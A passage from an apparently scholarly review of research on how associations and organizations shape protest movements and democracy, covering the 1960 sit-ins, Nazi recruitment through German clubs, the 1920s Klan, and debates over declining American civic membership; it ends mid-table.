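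The size of the NAACP's membership had no detectable effect, although the NAACP had far more money than CORE. Andrews and Biggs conclude that an organization helped when it had gathered a cadre, a small core of committed activists who could act quickly. The CORE chapter that began the sit-ins in Tallahassee, Florida, had 18 dues-paying members. In Nashville, a handful of students had been attending a nonviolence workshop since the previous fall. One of them, John Lewis, later recalled that 90 to 95 percent of the people who turned up the week before the first sit-in had no such training but were ready to go.

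The estimates for organizations are imprecise because so few cities had CORE or college chapters. The multiplier for CORE could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.3 to 6, and it is unclear from these data whether CORE mattered more than the SCLC or the college chapters. Some cities also didn't fit the pattern. Six had sit-ins without any movement organization, not even an NAACP branch, and ten had SCLC affiliates but no sit-ins. One of the ten was New Orleans, where students at Dillard University held back under threat of expulsion.

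News reports did more than personal ties to spread the sit-ins from city to city. The chance of a sit-in in a city rose sharply in the three days after one began in another city whose newspaper circulated there. Andrews and Biggs used shared membership in an athletic league as a rough measure of friendships between colleges, and found no such effect. Participants' recollections fit this finding. Lonnie King, a student in Atlanta, read about Greensboro in a newspaper and showed the article to a friend, and the two went on to lead the city's sit-ins. Charles Jones, who led the sit-ins in Charlotte, heard the news on his car radio. Within each city, though, students recruited one another in person.

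Outside organizers usually arrived after the first sit-in. CORE and the NAACP sent staff to North Carolina within two weeks and provided training, legal help and money. Gordon Carey of CORE later said of the students that "we were not leaders; we were followers." Andrews and Biggs think the outside support was vital to keeping the campaigns going, but their model covers only first sit-ins and did not test this.

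These results weaken the claim that mass membership organizations launched the sit-ins, but they do less damage to the broader claim that the sit-ins had an organizational base. The strongest predictor, the number of Black students, measures how many people belonged to an institution where they lived close together and could talk every day. Sit-ins were also more likely in cities where fewer Black men were unemployed or confined to unskilled work, so adults could better afford to support the students. The model includes the SCLC's network of activist ministers but no measure of ordinary congregations, so it cannot show whether cities with strong churches were more likely to protest than cities with weak ones.

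Michael Biggs came closer to testing the role of churches in *Who Joined the Sit-ins and Why* (2006), using a survey of 255 Black students from the early 1960s. Frequent churchgoers were less likely to join the sit-ins, but students were more likely to join where ministers were activists. That fits McAdam's revised view. A congregation helped the movement if its leaders had turned it toward protest, and otherwise churchgoing may have kept students away.

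### Whether formal organization blunts protest

Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward argued in *Poor People's Movements* (1977) that formal organizations can harm protest movements. They studied movements of the unemployed, industrial workers, Black Southerners and welfare recipients in the United States, and concluded that poor people win concessions mainly by causing disruption, such as by striking, rioting or refusing to pay rent. Periods of unrest are rare and short. Organizers tend to spend them signing up members and setting up an office, and officials encourage this by offering the leaders meetings and funds. By the time the unrest dies down, the organization depends on the officials it meant to oppose, who no longer have much reason to concede anything.

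The NAACP gives this argument some support. Its national leaders at first opposed the sit-ins that its own youth councils began in Kansas and Oklahoma in 1958, and its huge membership did not make sit-ins more likely in 1960. A large organization with property, staff and court cases has a lot to lose. But its college chapters helped start sit-ins, and the young people who ignored their elders' caution had often met through groups that the elders maintained. Its national staff responded quickly once the sit-ins began, and its lawyers had spent decades winning the rulings that made segregation look vulnerable.

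William Gamson's *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975) compares a sample of 53 American groups that challenged those in power between 1800 and 1945, including many failed groups that few people remember. Gamson recorded whether each group's opponents came to accept it as a legitimate representative, and whether its supporters gained new advantages, such as higher wages or a change in the law. Twenty groups achieved both, 22 achieved neither, and the rest achieved only one.

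Groups that Gamson classed as bureaucratic, meaning they had a written constitution, a membership list and several levels of internal organization, won new advantages more often. Fifteen of these 24 groups did so, compared with 11 of the other 29. The gap was even larger between groups that offered selective incentives, the separate rewards in Olson's theory, and those that did not. Nine of the 11 groups that offered them won new advantages, compared with 17 of the other 42.

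These comparisons don't establish that organization caused the successes. The sociologist Jack Goldstone reanalyzed Gamson's data in 1980 and argued that a group's goals and the timing of national crises explained the results better. Groups that wanted to remove their opponents from power nearly always failed, and most of the others eventually won something however they were organized. Gamson's sample also includes only groups with enough structure to leave a record. Researchers can use it to compare tightly and loosely organized challengers, but not to test Piven and Cloward's claim that people might have gained more from disruption without any formal organization.

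Protest may also produce organization. Biggs and Andrews (2010), in *From Protest to Organization*, observe that several theories predict a wave of protest will make movement organizations grow. The sit-ins led to the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee, one of the most important of these organizations, which activists formed after a conference in April 1960. A researcher who arrived in 1961 and found strong organizations in the cities with the most protest could easily have mistaken a result of the protest for its cause. Where researchers have measured organization before the protest, its effect has sometimes been small. Carol Conell and Samuel Cohn, for example, found that unionization had no effect on strikes among French coal miners between 1890 and 1935.

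### Campaigns to overthrow governments

A campaign to desegregate lunch counters might need less organization than one to bring down a government. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011) covers 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that sought to remove a government, expel an occupier or secede. The mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 percent of the time and the violent ones 26 percent. Chenoweth and Stephan attribute the difference mainly to participation. Far more people can join a strike or a march than a guerrilla army, and a large and varied crowd is more likely to include relatives and neighbors of the soldiers ordered to stop it.

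Success has since become less common. Chenoweth reported in 2020 that fewer than 34 percent of nonviolent campaigns had succeeded since 2010. Average peak participation had also fallen, from 2.7 percent of the population in the 1990s to 1.3 percent. A weaker organizational base might explain the decline, and Chenoweth notes that many recent campaigns relied on street demonstrations assembled quickly through social media. But governments had also learned from earlier defeats and become better at dividing and discrediting their opponents, so the success rate alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

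Charles Butcher, John Laidlaw Gray and Liesel Mitchell (2018) found that nonviolent campaigns were more likely to succeed when trade unions joined them. Jonathan Pinckney, Butcher and Jessica Maves Braithwaite (2022) studied the organizations behind campaigns in Africa from 1990 to 2015. They found that countries became more democratic after campaigns in which unions, religious bodies, professional associations and similar groups had played a larger part. These groups predated the campaigns and expected to outlast them, so they could hold a new government to its promises.

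Sirianne Dahlum, Carl Henrik Knutsen and Tore Wig (2019) classified opposition movements since 1900 by the social group that dominated them. Movements of industrial workers were the most likely to bring democracy, followed by those of the urban middle class. This could be because workers had unions, or because they could stop the factories, railways and ports that governments depended on. An equally well-organized peasant movement could not do that. The study measures social class directly and organization only indirectly, so it can't fully separate workers' ability to act together from the leverage they gained by doing so.

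Selection can bias all of this research in either direction. Chenoweth and Stephan counted a campaign only once it had drawn at least 1,000 participants, which leaves out attempts that failed early for lack of organization. That would make organization look less important than it is. But unions and churches may wait to join until a campaign looks likely to win, which would make organization look more important than it is.

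The second is repression, which can shape both organization and outcome. A government that allows independent unions may also be less willing to shoot demonstrators, so campaigns with unions could succeed more often even if the unions contributed nothing. Repression had a strong influence in the American South. The odds of a sit-in on any given day were about an eighth as high in Deep South cities as in similar cities elsewhere, and Alabama banned the NAACP altogether in 1956. Andrews and Biggs could allow for such differences among cities under one national government, but researchers who compare dictatorships have cruder measures. Repression doesn't always destroy the organizational base, though. Within days of Alabama's ban, the minister Fred Shuttlesworth and others in Birmingham founded a new organization, which they ran through their churches.

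East Germany in 1989 is a hard case for the view that successful protest requires organization. The state had suppressed or taken over nearly every independent association, and the main opposition groups were only weeks old. Yet on October 9 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and within weeks the government fell. The sociologists Karl-Dieter Opp and Christiane Gern surveyed Leipzig residents afterward and found that friends critical of the regime had done more to draw people in than membership in opposition groups. But St. Nicholas Church had held peace prayers every Monday for years, so anyone who wanted to protest knew when and where to find others. The government was also unusually weak because the Soviet Union would no longer send troops to save it, and a little organization may be enough against a government that is close to giving way.

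### The "No Kings" protests

The United States has recently seen some of the largest demonstrations in its history, although many of its older associations have shrunk. Opponents of President Donald Trump held "No Kings" protests across the country on June 14 and October 18, 2025, and again on March 28, 2026. Organizers estimated that about 7 million people attended some 2,700 events in October, and independent estimates were somewhat lower. Seven million is about 2 percent of the population, a larger share than the average peak turnout of the campaigns that Chenoweth counted in the 2010s, though those campaigns aimed to overthrow a government.

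Several kinds of organization backed the protests. Indivisible, which began as an online guide to lobbying Congress after the 2016 election, has national staff and a network of local volunteer groups. The American Civil Liberties Union is mainly a professional advocacy group, run by staff and supported by donors. Teachers' and service workers' unions took part, and so did 50501, a loose network that started online in early 2025. National groups set the date and provided a slogan, safety training and a map of events, while local volunteers organized most of the gatherings. The protests are therefore poor evidence that people can mobilize without organizations, but they suggest that fairly new organizations can draw a larger crowd in one day than the civil rights movement ever did.

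The sociologist Dana Fisher and her colleagues have surveyed people at the "No Kings" protests about who they are, what moved them and whether they came through a group. These surveys can't show that belonging to a group made people more likely to attend, because they leave out those who stayed home, whom McAdam could include in his study of Freedom Summer. Taking part also required much less of most participants than the campaigns of 1955 and 1960 did. A person can attend a Saturday rally near home without risking a job or relying on others for bail or a ride to work the next day. A long strike or boycott would be a harder test of what the groups behind "No Kings" can sustain.

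## Historical evidence that dense associations can serve anti-democratic movements

Associations can mobilize their members to demand voting rights or to take those rights from others. In Germany before 1933, people joined the Nazi Party faster in towns with more clubs, and in the United States in the 1920s, the Ku Klux Klan recruited through lodges and churches. Both cases support the claim that existing groups make collective action easier, as well as Tocqueville's warning that freedom of association could be destructive in some nations.

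### Clubs and parties in Weimar Germany

After the Second World War, the political theorist Hannah Arendt and the sociologist William Kornhauser blamed the fall of the Weimar Republic, Germany's first democracy, partly on a lack of associations, which they thought had left isolated people open to Hitler's appeal. Germans had in fact joined so many clubs that they joked that any three of them who met were likely to draw up by-laws. *Civil Society and the Collapse of the Weimar Republic* (Berman 1997) argues that these many associations contributed to the republic's collapse.

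Berman thinks the weakness lay in the political parties. The liberal and conservative parties that most middle-class Protestants supported had begun as loose circles of local notables, who did little between elections. When these parties failed to help in hard times, people put their energy into clubs instead, which left the parties even weaker. The inflation of 1922–23 made this worse, and by 1928 splinter parties were outpolling the traditional parties of the center. Clubs did little to hold the country together, because socialists, Catholics and middle-class Protestants each had their own choirs and bird-watching societies.

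The Nazis won 2.6 percent of the vote in 1928 and were the largest party four years later. In the late 1920s they set out to recruit middle-class "joiners" who had given up on the older parties. These people knew how to run a meeting, had many acquaintances, and could tell the party what worried farmers or shopkeepers. In the university town of Marburg, the historian Rudy Koshar traced 200 Nazi adherents who had 375 ties to other local groups. By January 1933 about one in four of the town's voluntary groups had at least one Nazi member.

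The Nazi Party also took over whole organizations. The Reichslandbund, a farmers' league, had 5.6 million members. In November 1930 the party's agricultural office told its staff to place representatives in every rural body, down to the riding clubs. Party supporters took junior posts in the league and then senior ones, and soon one of its four presidents was a Nazi. The league endorsed the party in 1932.

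Berman concludes that associations are a "politically neutral multiplier", whose effects depend on the political setting. She argues that clubs drew people away from the parties and supplied the Nazis with activists and contacts. The first claim is hard to establish because inflation and quarrels among party leaders could have weakened the parties anyway. Researchers can test the second by comparing towns.

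### Counting clubs in 229 towns

Satyanath, Voigtländer and Voth (2017), in *Bowling for Fascism*, compared the density of associations in German towns with Nazi Party membership. They asked local archives across present-day Germany for city directories from the 1920s and obtained them for 229 towns and cities. The directories listed 22,127 associations, nearly half of them sports clubs, choirs, gymnastics clubs and animal breeders' societies. The researchers left out political and religious groups. For Nazi membership, they used a random sample of the party's membership cards, which included 9,169 people who joined in these towns between 1925 and January 1933.

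About 35 of every 1,000 residents joined the Nazi Party over those years in the half of the towns with more clubs per resident, compared with about 28 in the other half. Big cities and towns with many factory workers had fewer clubs per resident, and workers and Catholics were slower to join the party. When Satyanath and colleagues controlled for town size, religion and the share of blue-collar workers, the link between clubs and party membership became slightly stronger. When they compared only towns within the same state, the link weakened by about half and was statistically significant only at the 10 percent level.

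Something else about a town could still explain both its clubs and its Nazi membership. A strongly nationalist town, for example, might have had more of both. Satyanath and colleagues therefore looked at club life in the 1860s, using the membership of gymnastics clubs and attendance at a national singing festival in 1861. Those early clubs tended to favor parliaments and civil rights, so they are unlikely to reflect Nazi leanings. Towns where they had flourished still had more clubs in the 1920s, and more people there joined the Nazi Party. This is good evidence that the clubs mattered, provided that club life in the 1860s was linked to Nazi membership only through the clubs of the 1920s. The result was no longer statistically significant when the researchers compared towns within the same state.

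They also followed each town over time, which removes the influence of any traits that stayed fixed. Existing Nazis recruited new members at a higher rate in towns with more clubs. Among 92 towns with a medieval Jewish community, those that had attacked their Jews during the Black Death had no more clubs in the 1920s than the others, so old local antisemitism probably doesn't explain the link.

Clubs seem to have mattered most while the Nazi Party was small. Few people then knew a Nazi, and a well-regarded clubmate who had joined could make the party look respectable. Emil Wissner, a Marburg salesman, had belonged to two gymnastics clubs since 1904. He joined the party in 1929 and won over many others through his clubs.

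The directories used to count clubs don't list how many people belonged to each one, and comparing towns can't show whether club members were the ones who joined the Nazi party. Koshar's work in Marburg helps with the second problem, since new Nazis there had more club memberships on average than people who didn't join. The directories also date from the 1920s, so they can't show whether clubs weakened after 1930 and left an opening for the Nazis, as some historians believe.

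Berman wrote that the Nazis would never have won over so many citizens if civil society had been weaker, but the town data support only a weaker claim. The party recruited heavily even where clubs were relatively scarce. It averaged 40 percent of the vote in the March 1933 election, and towns with many more clubs than average gave it only about 1.4 percentage points more.

### Whether bridging ties protect democracy

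Defenders of associations might blame the harm on bonding ties, since exclusive clubs could breed contempt for outsiders while clubs that mixed people together would teach tolerance. To test this, Satyanath and colleagues classified clubs as bridging or bonding. They counted a chess club as bridging, since anyone who liked chess could join, and a gentlemen's club for landowners and the new rich as bonding.

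The table shows the change in Nazi Party joining, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation rise (a typical difference between towns) in each kind of club.

| Kind of club | Change in Nazi joining |
|---|---|
| All clubs | +0.25 |
| Civic clubs, such as chess, hiking and music | +0.24 |
| Military clubs | +0.29 |
| Bridging clubs | +0.17 |
| Bonding clubs | +0.29 |

Towns with more bridging clubs had more Nazis, the opposite of what one would expect if bridging ties had protected democracy. The link was stronger for bonding clubs, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Towns with many clubs of one kind also tended to have many of the other, so their effects are hard to tell apart.

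The evidence doesn't rule out a narrower version of the defense. The researchers classified clubs by who could join and had no records of who did. If socialists and middle-class Protestants each had their own choirs, many clubs that were open in principle may never have bridged the most important divide. Clubs that did connect those groups might have had a different effect, but there may have been too few to study.

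The Stahlhelm, a veterans' association with over half a million members at its peak, is harder for defenders of associations to explain. It drew men from different classes and regions and from both the liberal and conservative camps, and it ran itself fairly democratically. It was also fiercely antisocialist, and its members formed ties across class lines partly by uniting against political opponents. Berman argues that it helped destroy the moderate parties' local support.

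### Strong parties and stable governments

Germany's states had their own governments, and some were much more stable than the republic as a whole. Satyanath and colleagues scored each state on how long its longest-serving government and party had held office, and on how often the moderate parties that supported the republic had taken part in government. In the less stable states, a one standard deviation increase in clubs was associated with a 0.44 standard deviation increase in people joining the Nazi Party. In the more stable states, the association was about zero.

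The researchers analyzed Prussia separately because it contained about half the towns. There the figure was 0.14, too small to distinguish from chance. A coalition of democratic parties governed Prussia from 1919 to 1932. Its police cracked down on paramilitary groups, and it barred Hitler from speaking for long periods.

Stable states may have differed from unstable ones in other ways, and the comparison includes only 106 towns outside Prussia. But Berman's account of workers and Catholics supports the same conclusion. The Social Democrats and the Catholic Center Party, which defended the republic at least until its last years, each had close ties to a wide range of clubs. Their supporters also lived among dense associations, but were less likely than other Germans to vote Nazi.

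The sociologist Dylan Riley reached a similar conclusion about other countries. According to Satyanath and colleagues, he used evidence from 20 Italian regions to argue that associations helped fascism grow, and he holds that social capital can undermine democracy where parties are not well established. In Spain, the Catholic Church dominated associational life, which fitted a more traditional kind of authoritarian rule. Riley's argument complicates Putnam's view that northern Italy's long tradition of associations produced good regional government, because fascism also grew strong in much of the north.

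The Italian evidence is mixed, however. In a study of election results, the political scientist Spencer Wellhofer found that civic associations slowed the fascists in some elections. Both findings could be right, because Mussolini came to power in 1922 mainly through party branches and armed squads, with few seats in parliament. In *Pathways to Fascism*, a review of Riley's book, Paxton notes that Riley chose Italy, Spain and Romania because older theories struggle to explain their authoritarian outcomes. Cases chosen this way can show how associations might help a dictatorship, but not how often they do. Britain and Sweden also had many associations between the wars but remained democracies.

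### The Ku Klux Klan of the 1920s

William J. Simmons, a former preacher who had made his living organizing fraternal lodges, revived the Klan in Georgia in 1915. He modeled it on a lodge, with secret rituals and elaborate titles, and admitted only white, native-born Protestants. The Klan was hostile to Black people, Catholics, Jews and immigrants, and some of its members flogged or killed people. It stayed small until 1920, when Simmons hired two publicists who sent out recruiters, each of whom kept $4 of every new member's $10 fee.

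Ku Klux Klan recruiters often started with Masonic lodges and Protestant churches. Ministers could join free, and Klansmen in robes would interrupt Sunday services to hand over donations. Local chapters, called klaverns, held picnics and parades as well as secret meetings, and belonged to statewide "realms" under a national head. Estimates of peak membership in the mid-1920s range from about 2 million to 5 million. The historian Leonard Moore estimated in *Citizen Klansmen* (1991) that between a quarter and a third of native-born white men in Indiana joined.

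*Hatred and Profits* (Fryer and Levitt 2012) found that Klansmen were better educated than the typical American and more likely to hold professional jobs. This fits poorly with the theory that such movements attract mainly isolated and marginal people. The Klan recruiters' methods suggest that lodges and churches made recruiting easier, but don't prove that towns with more lodges produced more Klansmen.

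Fryer and Levitt also concluded that the Klan had little effect on elections or laws, though many historians disagree. Klan members helped elect a governor of Indiana in 1924. They also backed a 1922 Oregon law that would have forced nearly all children into public schools and closed most Catholic ones. The major parties did little to stop the Klan, and the Democrats' 1924 convention narrowly refused to condemn it by name. The courts did more than the parties. In 1925 the Supreme Court struck down the Oregon law, and a jury convicted the Klan's Indiana leader, D. C. Stephenson, of murder. Members then left in large numbers.

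### Social capital and votes for Donald Trump

Evidence from the 2016 US election seems to contradict the German findings. In *Who Voted for Trump?*, Giuliano and Wacziarg (2020) compared about 2,500 counties using an index of social capital that combines the number of associations with measures such as voter turnout. They compared counties within the same state and controlled for education, income, race, unemployment and other differences. In counties one standard deviation higher on the index, Trump's vote share was about 1.4 percentage points lower in the Republican primaries and about 1 point lower in the general election. The result held when they used only associations to measure social capital. They cite a 2018 study by Tito Boeri and colleagues that found a similar pattern for populist parties in Europe and Latin America.

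Giuliano and Wacziarg suggest that people with many social ties cope better when they lose a job, and so have less reason to blame immigrants or elites. Someone they know might help them find another job, for example. Friends may also discourage views that are unusual in their circle, but the same pressure would favor a populist once most of the circle agreed with him.

Associations could therefore make fewer people want a radical movement while helping one spread once it has some followers. The German study mostly concerns the spread of a small party that needed committed members to recruit others face to face. Trump was famous and became a major party's nominee, so voters didn't need a clubmate to introduce them to him. Voting also takes much less commitment than joining a party. The political setting differed too, and the link between clubs and Nazi membership disappeared in Germany's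 more stable states.

Rodríguez-Pose, Lee and Lipp (2020), in *Golfing with Trump*, found that social capital could help Trump in some places. Between 2012 and 2016, the Republican share of the vote rose most in counties that had lost jobs and people over many years but still had fairly strong social capital. They think people in close communities felt one another's losses as their own and voted accordingly.

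This doesn't necessarily conflict with Giuliano and Wacziarg's result, because one study measures the size of Trump's vote and the other measures the change from the previous election. Suppose a declining county with many clubs went from 50 to 58 percent Republican, and a similar county with few clubs went from 59 to 60. The first county would have swung further toward Trump but given him a smaller share.

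Associations give people the capacity to act together, and parties, courts and governments help determine how they use it. A decline in associations would weaken movements that threaten democracy as well as those that defend it. Berman argued that reviving local clubs, such as bird-watching groups and bowling leagues, would probably do little to repair American democracy unless the country's political institutions also recovered.

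## Surveys of group membership in the United States

If existing groups make collective action easier, for good or ill, it matters whether Americans still belong to them. Putnam argued in 1995 that Americans had been leaving these groups for decades, and researchers have disputed this ever since. Most of the evidence suggests that far fewer Americans went to meetings, sat on committees or ran clubs in the 1990s than in the early 1970s. The share who belonged to at least one group fell much less, and the trend since the mid-2000s is unclear. People without a college degree are now much less likely than college graduates to join.

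### Putnam's evidence of decline

A club can gain members even as the share of eligible people who belong to it falls. Putnam therefore divided each association's membership by the number of people who could have joined. He used Catholic men for the Knights of Columbus, Jewish women for Hadassah, and rural children for the 4-H youth clubs. In his 1999 lecture *Civic Disengagement in Contemporary America*, Putnam explained that companies call this measure market share. He included only associations with local chapters where people met face to face.

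Nearly all of these associations enrolled a growing share of their potential members between 1900 and about 1960, apart from a steep drop during the Depression. Most doubled their share between 1945 and 1960. Then the shares leveled off and began to fall. The national federation of women's clubs peaked first, in 1957, and the Optimists last, in 1980. Club secretaries were slow to notice the decline because they counted members, and the pool of potential members was still growing. The American Medical Association more than doubled its membership between 1945 and 1991, although the share of doctors who belonged had peaked in 1961.

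Only old associations have long membership records, so these records could miss newer groups that people joined instead. Putnam checked them against surveys that asked about any kind of group. Over about 25 years, the Roper polling company asked some 415,000 Americans whether they had taken part in any of 12 civic or political activities in the past year. Between the early 1970s and the early 1990s, the share who had served as a club officer fell by about 40 percent, and the share who had gone to a public meeting on town or school affairs fell by 35 percent. Activities a person can do alone, such as signing a petition, fell by only 10 to 15 percent. Putnam suggested that small individual cutbacks add up to a larger loss in group activities, because each person who stays home gives the others less reason to go.

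In a yearly survey by the market research firm DDB, the average American reported going to 12 club meetings in 1975 and five in 1999. Putnam calculated that at this rate clubs would disappear in the 2010s, but they did not. *Tuning In, Tuning Out* (Putnam 1995) uses time diaries, in which people record everything they do in a day. The diaries imply that time spent on clubs and organizations fell by roughly half between 1965 and 1985.

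Keele (2004), in *Macro Measures And Mechanics of Social Capital*, combined more than 20 survey measures of civic engagement into a single index, which declined steadily between 1972 and 2000, by just over six points on a scale from 0 to 100. Most of the measures moved together, so the decline doesn't depend on one odd question. But Keele deliberately chose measures like Putnam's, so the index can't show whether Putnam's measures were well chosen.

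### How to count parent-teacher associations

The National PTA, the federation of American parent-teacher associations, had more than 12 million members in the mid-1960s, about 5 million in 1982 and about 7 million in the early 1990s. By 2022 it had 3 million members in 20,000 local chapters (Education Next, 2022). Putnam reported in 1999 that the share of parents who belonged had fallen by roughly half since the 1950s. He used the share rather than total membership because the baby boom had temporarily raised the number of parents.

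The choice of denominator can greatly change the measured trend in membership. Suppose a town had 1,000 families with 3,000 schoolchildren in 1960, and 1,200 smaller families with 2,000 schoolchildren in 1990, while its PTA shrank from 600 members to 400. Membership would have fallen from 60 to 33 per 100 families but stayed at 20 per 100 schoolchildren.

| Measure | 1960 | 1990 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
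| Members | 600 | 400 | Down 33% |
| Members per 100 families | 60 | 33 | Down 44% |
| Members per 100 schoolchildren | 20 | 20 | None |

All three measures are correct, but they are useful for different purposes. Members per family best shows how willing parents are to join. Members per child indicates how much help each school can expect. For a campaign that needs people to fill a hall, the total number of members may matter most.

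PTA records also leave out parents who organize without the PTA. If 150 parents in the town had left to run an independent group at one school, the number of organized parents would have fallen only from 600 to 550. Education Week (2012) reported that parents were active in independent groups at tens of thousands of schools. Some had left the PTA because they were tired of paying dues to the state and national bodies, and others because they disliked its stands on issues such as charter schools. Education Next adds that some parents thought the PTA was too white and too affluent.

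There is no yearly count of members in the independent groups, so nobody can tell how much of the PTA's loss they made up. These groups preserve ties among parents at one school, but parents who leave the PTA lose its links to other schools. In March 2025, 47 percent of adults with school-age children said they had attended a local school meeting, such as a PTA's, at least once, according to Marquette Law School's *Poll Results Illuminate American Civic Life*. Attending one meeting is much less demanding than membership, so this figure can't be compared with the old PTA figures.

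### Putnam's explanation for the decline

Putnam attributed about half of the decline to generational replacement, as a generation of keen joiners died out. In any single survey, older people belonged to more groups than younger ones. That could mean people join more as they age, or that people born earlier had always been more inclined to join.

To test whether people join more groups as they age, Putnam followed people born in the same years through successive rounds of the national General Social Survey. For example, Americans born in 1947 were 25 in 1972 and 47 in 1994. If age made people join, each generation's memberships should have risen over those years, but they fell more often than they rose. Putnam concluded that people born between about 1910 and 1940 were an unusually civic generation. After he adjusted for education, those born in the early 1920s belonged to about 1.9 groups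 each, compared with 1.1 for those born in the late 1960s.

More data can't fully separate the effects of age, generation and changing conditions, because a person's age is always the survey year minus the year of birth. The surveys would look the same whether each generation joined less than the one before, or people joined more as they aged while conditions steadily discouraged everyone from joining. Putnam acknowledged this problem and preferred the generational explanation because it was simpler.

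Putnam thought television was the main reason the generations differed. About 10 percent of American homes had a set in 1950 and 90 percent had one in 1959, so the civic generation was the last to grow up without it. People who watched more television belonged to fewer groups, even when he compared people with similar education, income and age. He cited a study of three Canadian towns in which people took less part in community activities after television arrived. In his 1999 lecture he attributed about a third of the decline to television, a share that overlaps with the half he attributed to generations. He attributed about 10 percent to changes in work, especially the growth of two-career families. He attributed another 10 percent to urban sprawl, although in 1995 he had ruled out the suburbs as a cause.

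These shares are much less certain than the decline itself. They come mostly from comparing people who differ in many ways, and Putnam conceded that people who don't want to take part may watch more television as a result.

### Which activities fell and which held steady

The political scientist Everett Ladd argued in 1996 that the data showed no erosion of social capital. Costa and Kahn (2002), in *Understanding the American Decline in Social Capital, 1952-1998*, summarize two of his objections: the fall in voting depended on which elections one compared, and surveys by Independent Sector, a coalition of charities, showed no overall decline in volunteering. These objections weaken the case Putnam made in 1995, but they don't explain why fewer people told Roper pollsters they had run a club or served on a committee.

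The sociologist Pamela Paxton (1999) used the General Social Survey from 1975 to 1994 to measure trust and associations separately. She found that people trusted one another less over time, but associations had not declined. Her measure of associations combined group memberships with evenings spent with friends and neighbors, so steady contact with friends could have partly hidden a fall in memberships.

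Costa and Kahn examined each activity separately, mostly among people aged 25 to 54, and drew on a wide range of surveys.

| Activity | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Belonged to any organization | 77% (1974) | 72% (1994) |
| Belonged to a church group | 40% (1974) | 31% (1994) |
| Belonged to a professional group | 15% (1974) | 23% (1994) |
| Volunteered in the past year | 29% (1974) | 26% (1989) |
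| Spent time on an organization on a given day | 8% (1965) | 5% (1985) |
| Spent an evening with neighbors more than once a month | 43% (1974) | 30% (1998) |
| Entertained at home at least 12 times in a year (married people) | 41% (1975) | 20% (1998) |

Most of the fall in membership came from church groups. Excluding those groups, the share of people who belonged to any group fell by only one percentage point, partly because more people joined professional groups. The share who often spent an evening with friends or relatives did not fall. The largest declines were in visiting and entertaining, which help people form ties but do not create officers or membership lists.

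The fall in membership looks larger after adjusting for education. Graduates join more groups and their number rose quickly, so membership should have risen. Among people in metropolitan areas with similar education and other characteristics, the chance of belonging to at least one group was about 10 percentage points lower in the early 1990s than in the late 1970s. This adjusted figure is the better guide to whether something had discouraged people from joining, but the unadjusted fall of five points better reflects how many members a campaign could call on.

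Costa and Kahn also disagreed with Putnam about the causes. They argued that people prefer to join groups with others like themselves, so they join less as their city becomes more unequal or more ethnically mixed. Higher wage inequality went with lower membership in sports, church and hobby clubs, where members spend time together, but not in professional organizations. They estimated that rising wage inequality accounted for 77 percent of the fall in volunteering among men, half of the fall among women, and about a third of the fall in group membership.

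Costa and Kahn attributed another part of the decline to the large number of women taking up paid work. But time diaries showed that women without jobs had cut back most on the time they gave to organizations, and Putnam had found that working women belonged to slightly more groups than housewives. Inequality is also far from proven as a cause. When Costa and Kahn tried to separate its effect on membership from those of other local conditions, their estimate became too imprecise to be of much use.

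In *Rethinking the Decline in Social Capital*, the political scientist April Clark extended the comparison to 1972–2012. She found little change in socializing or participation in voluntary organizations, but a large fall in trust. Once she accounted for education, race, religion and other differences, she found little sign that later generations were less trusting, which counts against Putnam's explanation for the decline in trust. Like Costa and Kahn, she found that people joined fewer organizations when inequality was higher.

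*Revisiting Declines in Social Capital* (Weiss et al., 2019) uses a different source, a supplement to the Census Bureau's main household survey. It combines answers to six questions about groups and neighbors, asked from 2008 to 2011 and again in 2013. People associated less during the recession that began in 2007, but group membership did not decline over the period as a whole. Five years is too short to say much about a change that Putnam traced over decades, and most of the civic generation had already retired or died by then.

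Putnam and his critics disagree partly about what counts as decline. Paxton and Clark mainly measured whether people belonged to groups and saw friends, while Putnam's most striking figures are for attending meetings, serving on committees and holding office. A club with 200 members but only 15 at its meetings would look healthy by the first standard and weak by the second. Campaigns rely mainly on the people who attend meetings and run groups, so Putnam's evidence is more relevant to the organizational base than his critics' findings on membership, although it ends in the 1990s.

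### Why the surveys are hard to compare

The General Social Survey stopped asking some of its key questions in 2004, which ended the best continuous record of group membership. Clark's analysis runs to 2012 but includes much less data on associations after 2004. Researchers have since relied on the census supplement and on separate polls with differently worded questions.

The wording of a survey question can greatly change how many people report belonging to a group. The General Social Survey showed people a long list of kinds of group, including unions and church groups, and about seven in ten said they belonged to at least one. Census interviewers now ask a single question about "any groups, organizations, or associations", and in recent surveys about three in ten people have reported belonging to one. Much of the difference may come from the list reminding people of groups they had forgotten,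 so comparing the two figures could make it look as if membership had collapsed.

Pew Research Center tested a list of nine kinds of group against a single question about membership, using more than 8,000 people (*How we measured Americans' engagement in public life*). People who picked something from the list also tended to say yes to the single question, so Pew used the single question. That is reasonable for finding out who joins, but it doesn't make the new figures comparable with those from the old list.

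People who belong to groups are also more likely to answer surveys. Suppose 300 people in a town of 1,000 belong to a group, and 40 percent of them answer a survey, compared with 20 percent of everyone else. The replies would come from 120 members and 140 non-members, so the survey would put membership at 46 percent instead of 30. If the response rate among non-members then fell to 15 percent, the figure would rise to 53 percent even though actual membership had not changed.

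Costa and Kahn compare two surveys with very different results. The Census Bureau found that about 20 percent of Americans volunteered in 1989, while Gallup put the figure at 54 percent a year later. About 95 percent of the households the Census Bureau approached took part, compared with about 20 percent of the people Gallup approached. Response rates explain only part of the gap, because Gallup's questions also prompted people to remember occasional volunteering.

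Falling response rates would tend to hide a decline in joining. But the General Social Survey's response rate rose between the 1970s and the 1990s, and Costa and Kahn point out that if this brought in less civic-minded people, the survey would exaggerate the decline.

### Who belongs to groups now

*How Americans Are Engaged With News, Politics, Religion and Civic Life* (Shearer, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew survey designed to reach people who usually ignore surveys. Between July and December 2025, 5,393 adults answered online, on paper or by telephone. Pew repeatedly contacted people who did not reply at first. Even so, only 28 percent of eligible households took part. About three in ten adults said they had belonged to a group, organization or association in the past 12 months.

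The researchers sorted people into four groups according to their answers to 19 questions about politics, community life, religion and news.

| Group | Share of adults | Belonged to a group | Volunteered | Attended a local government meeting | Contacted an elected official |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobilizers | 9% | 73% | 77% | 44% | 65% |
| Connectors | 28% | 65% | 42% | 14% | 13% |
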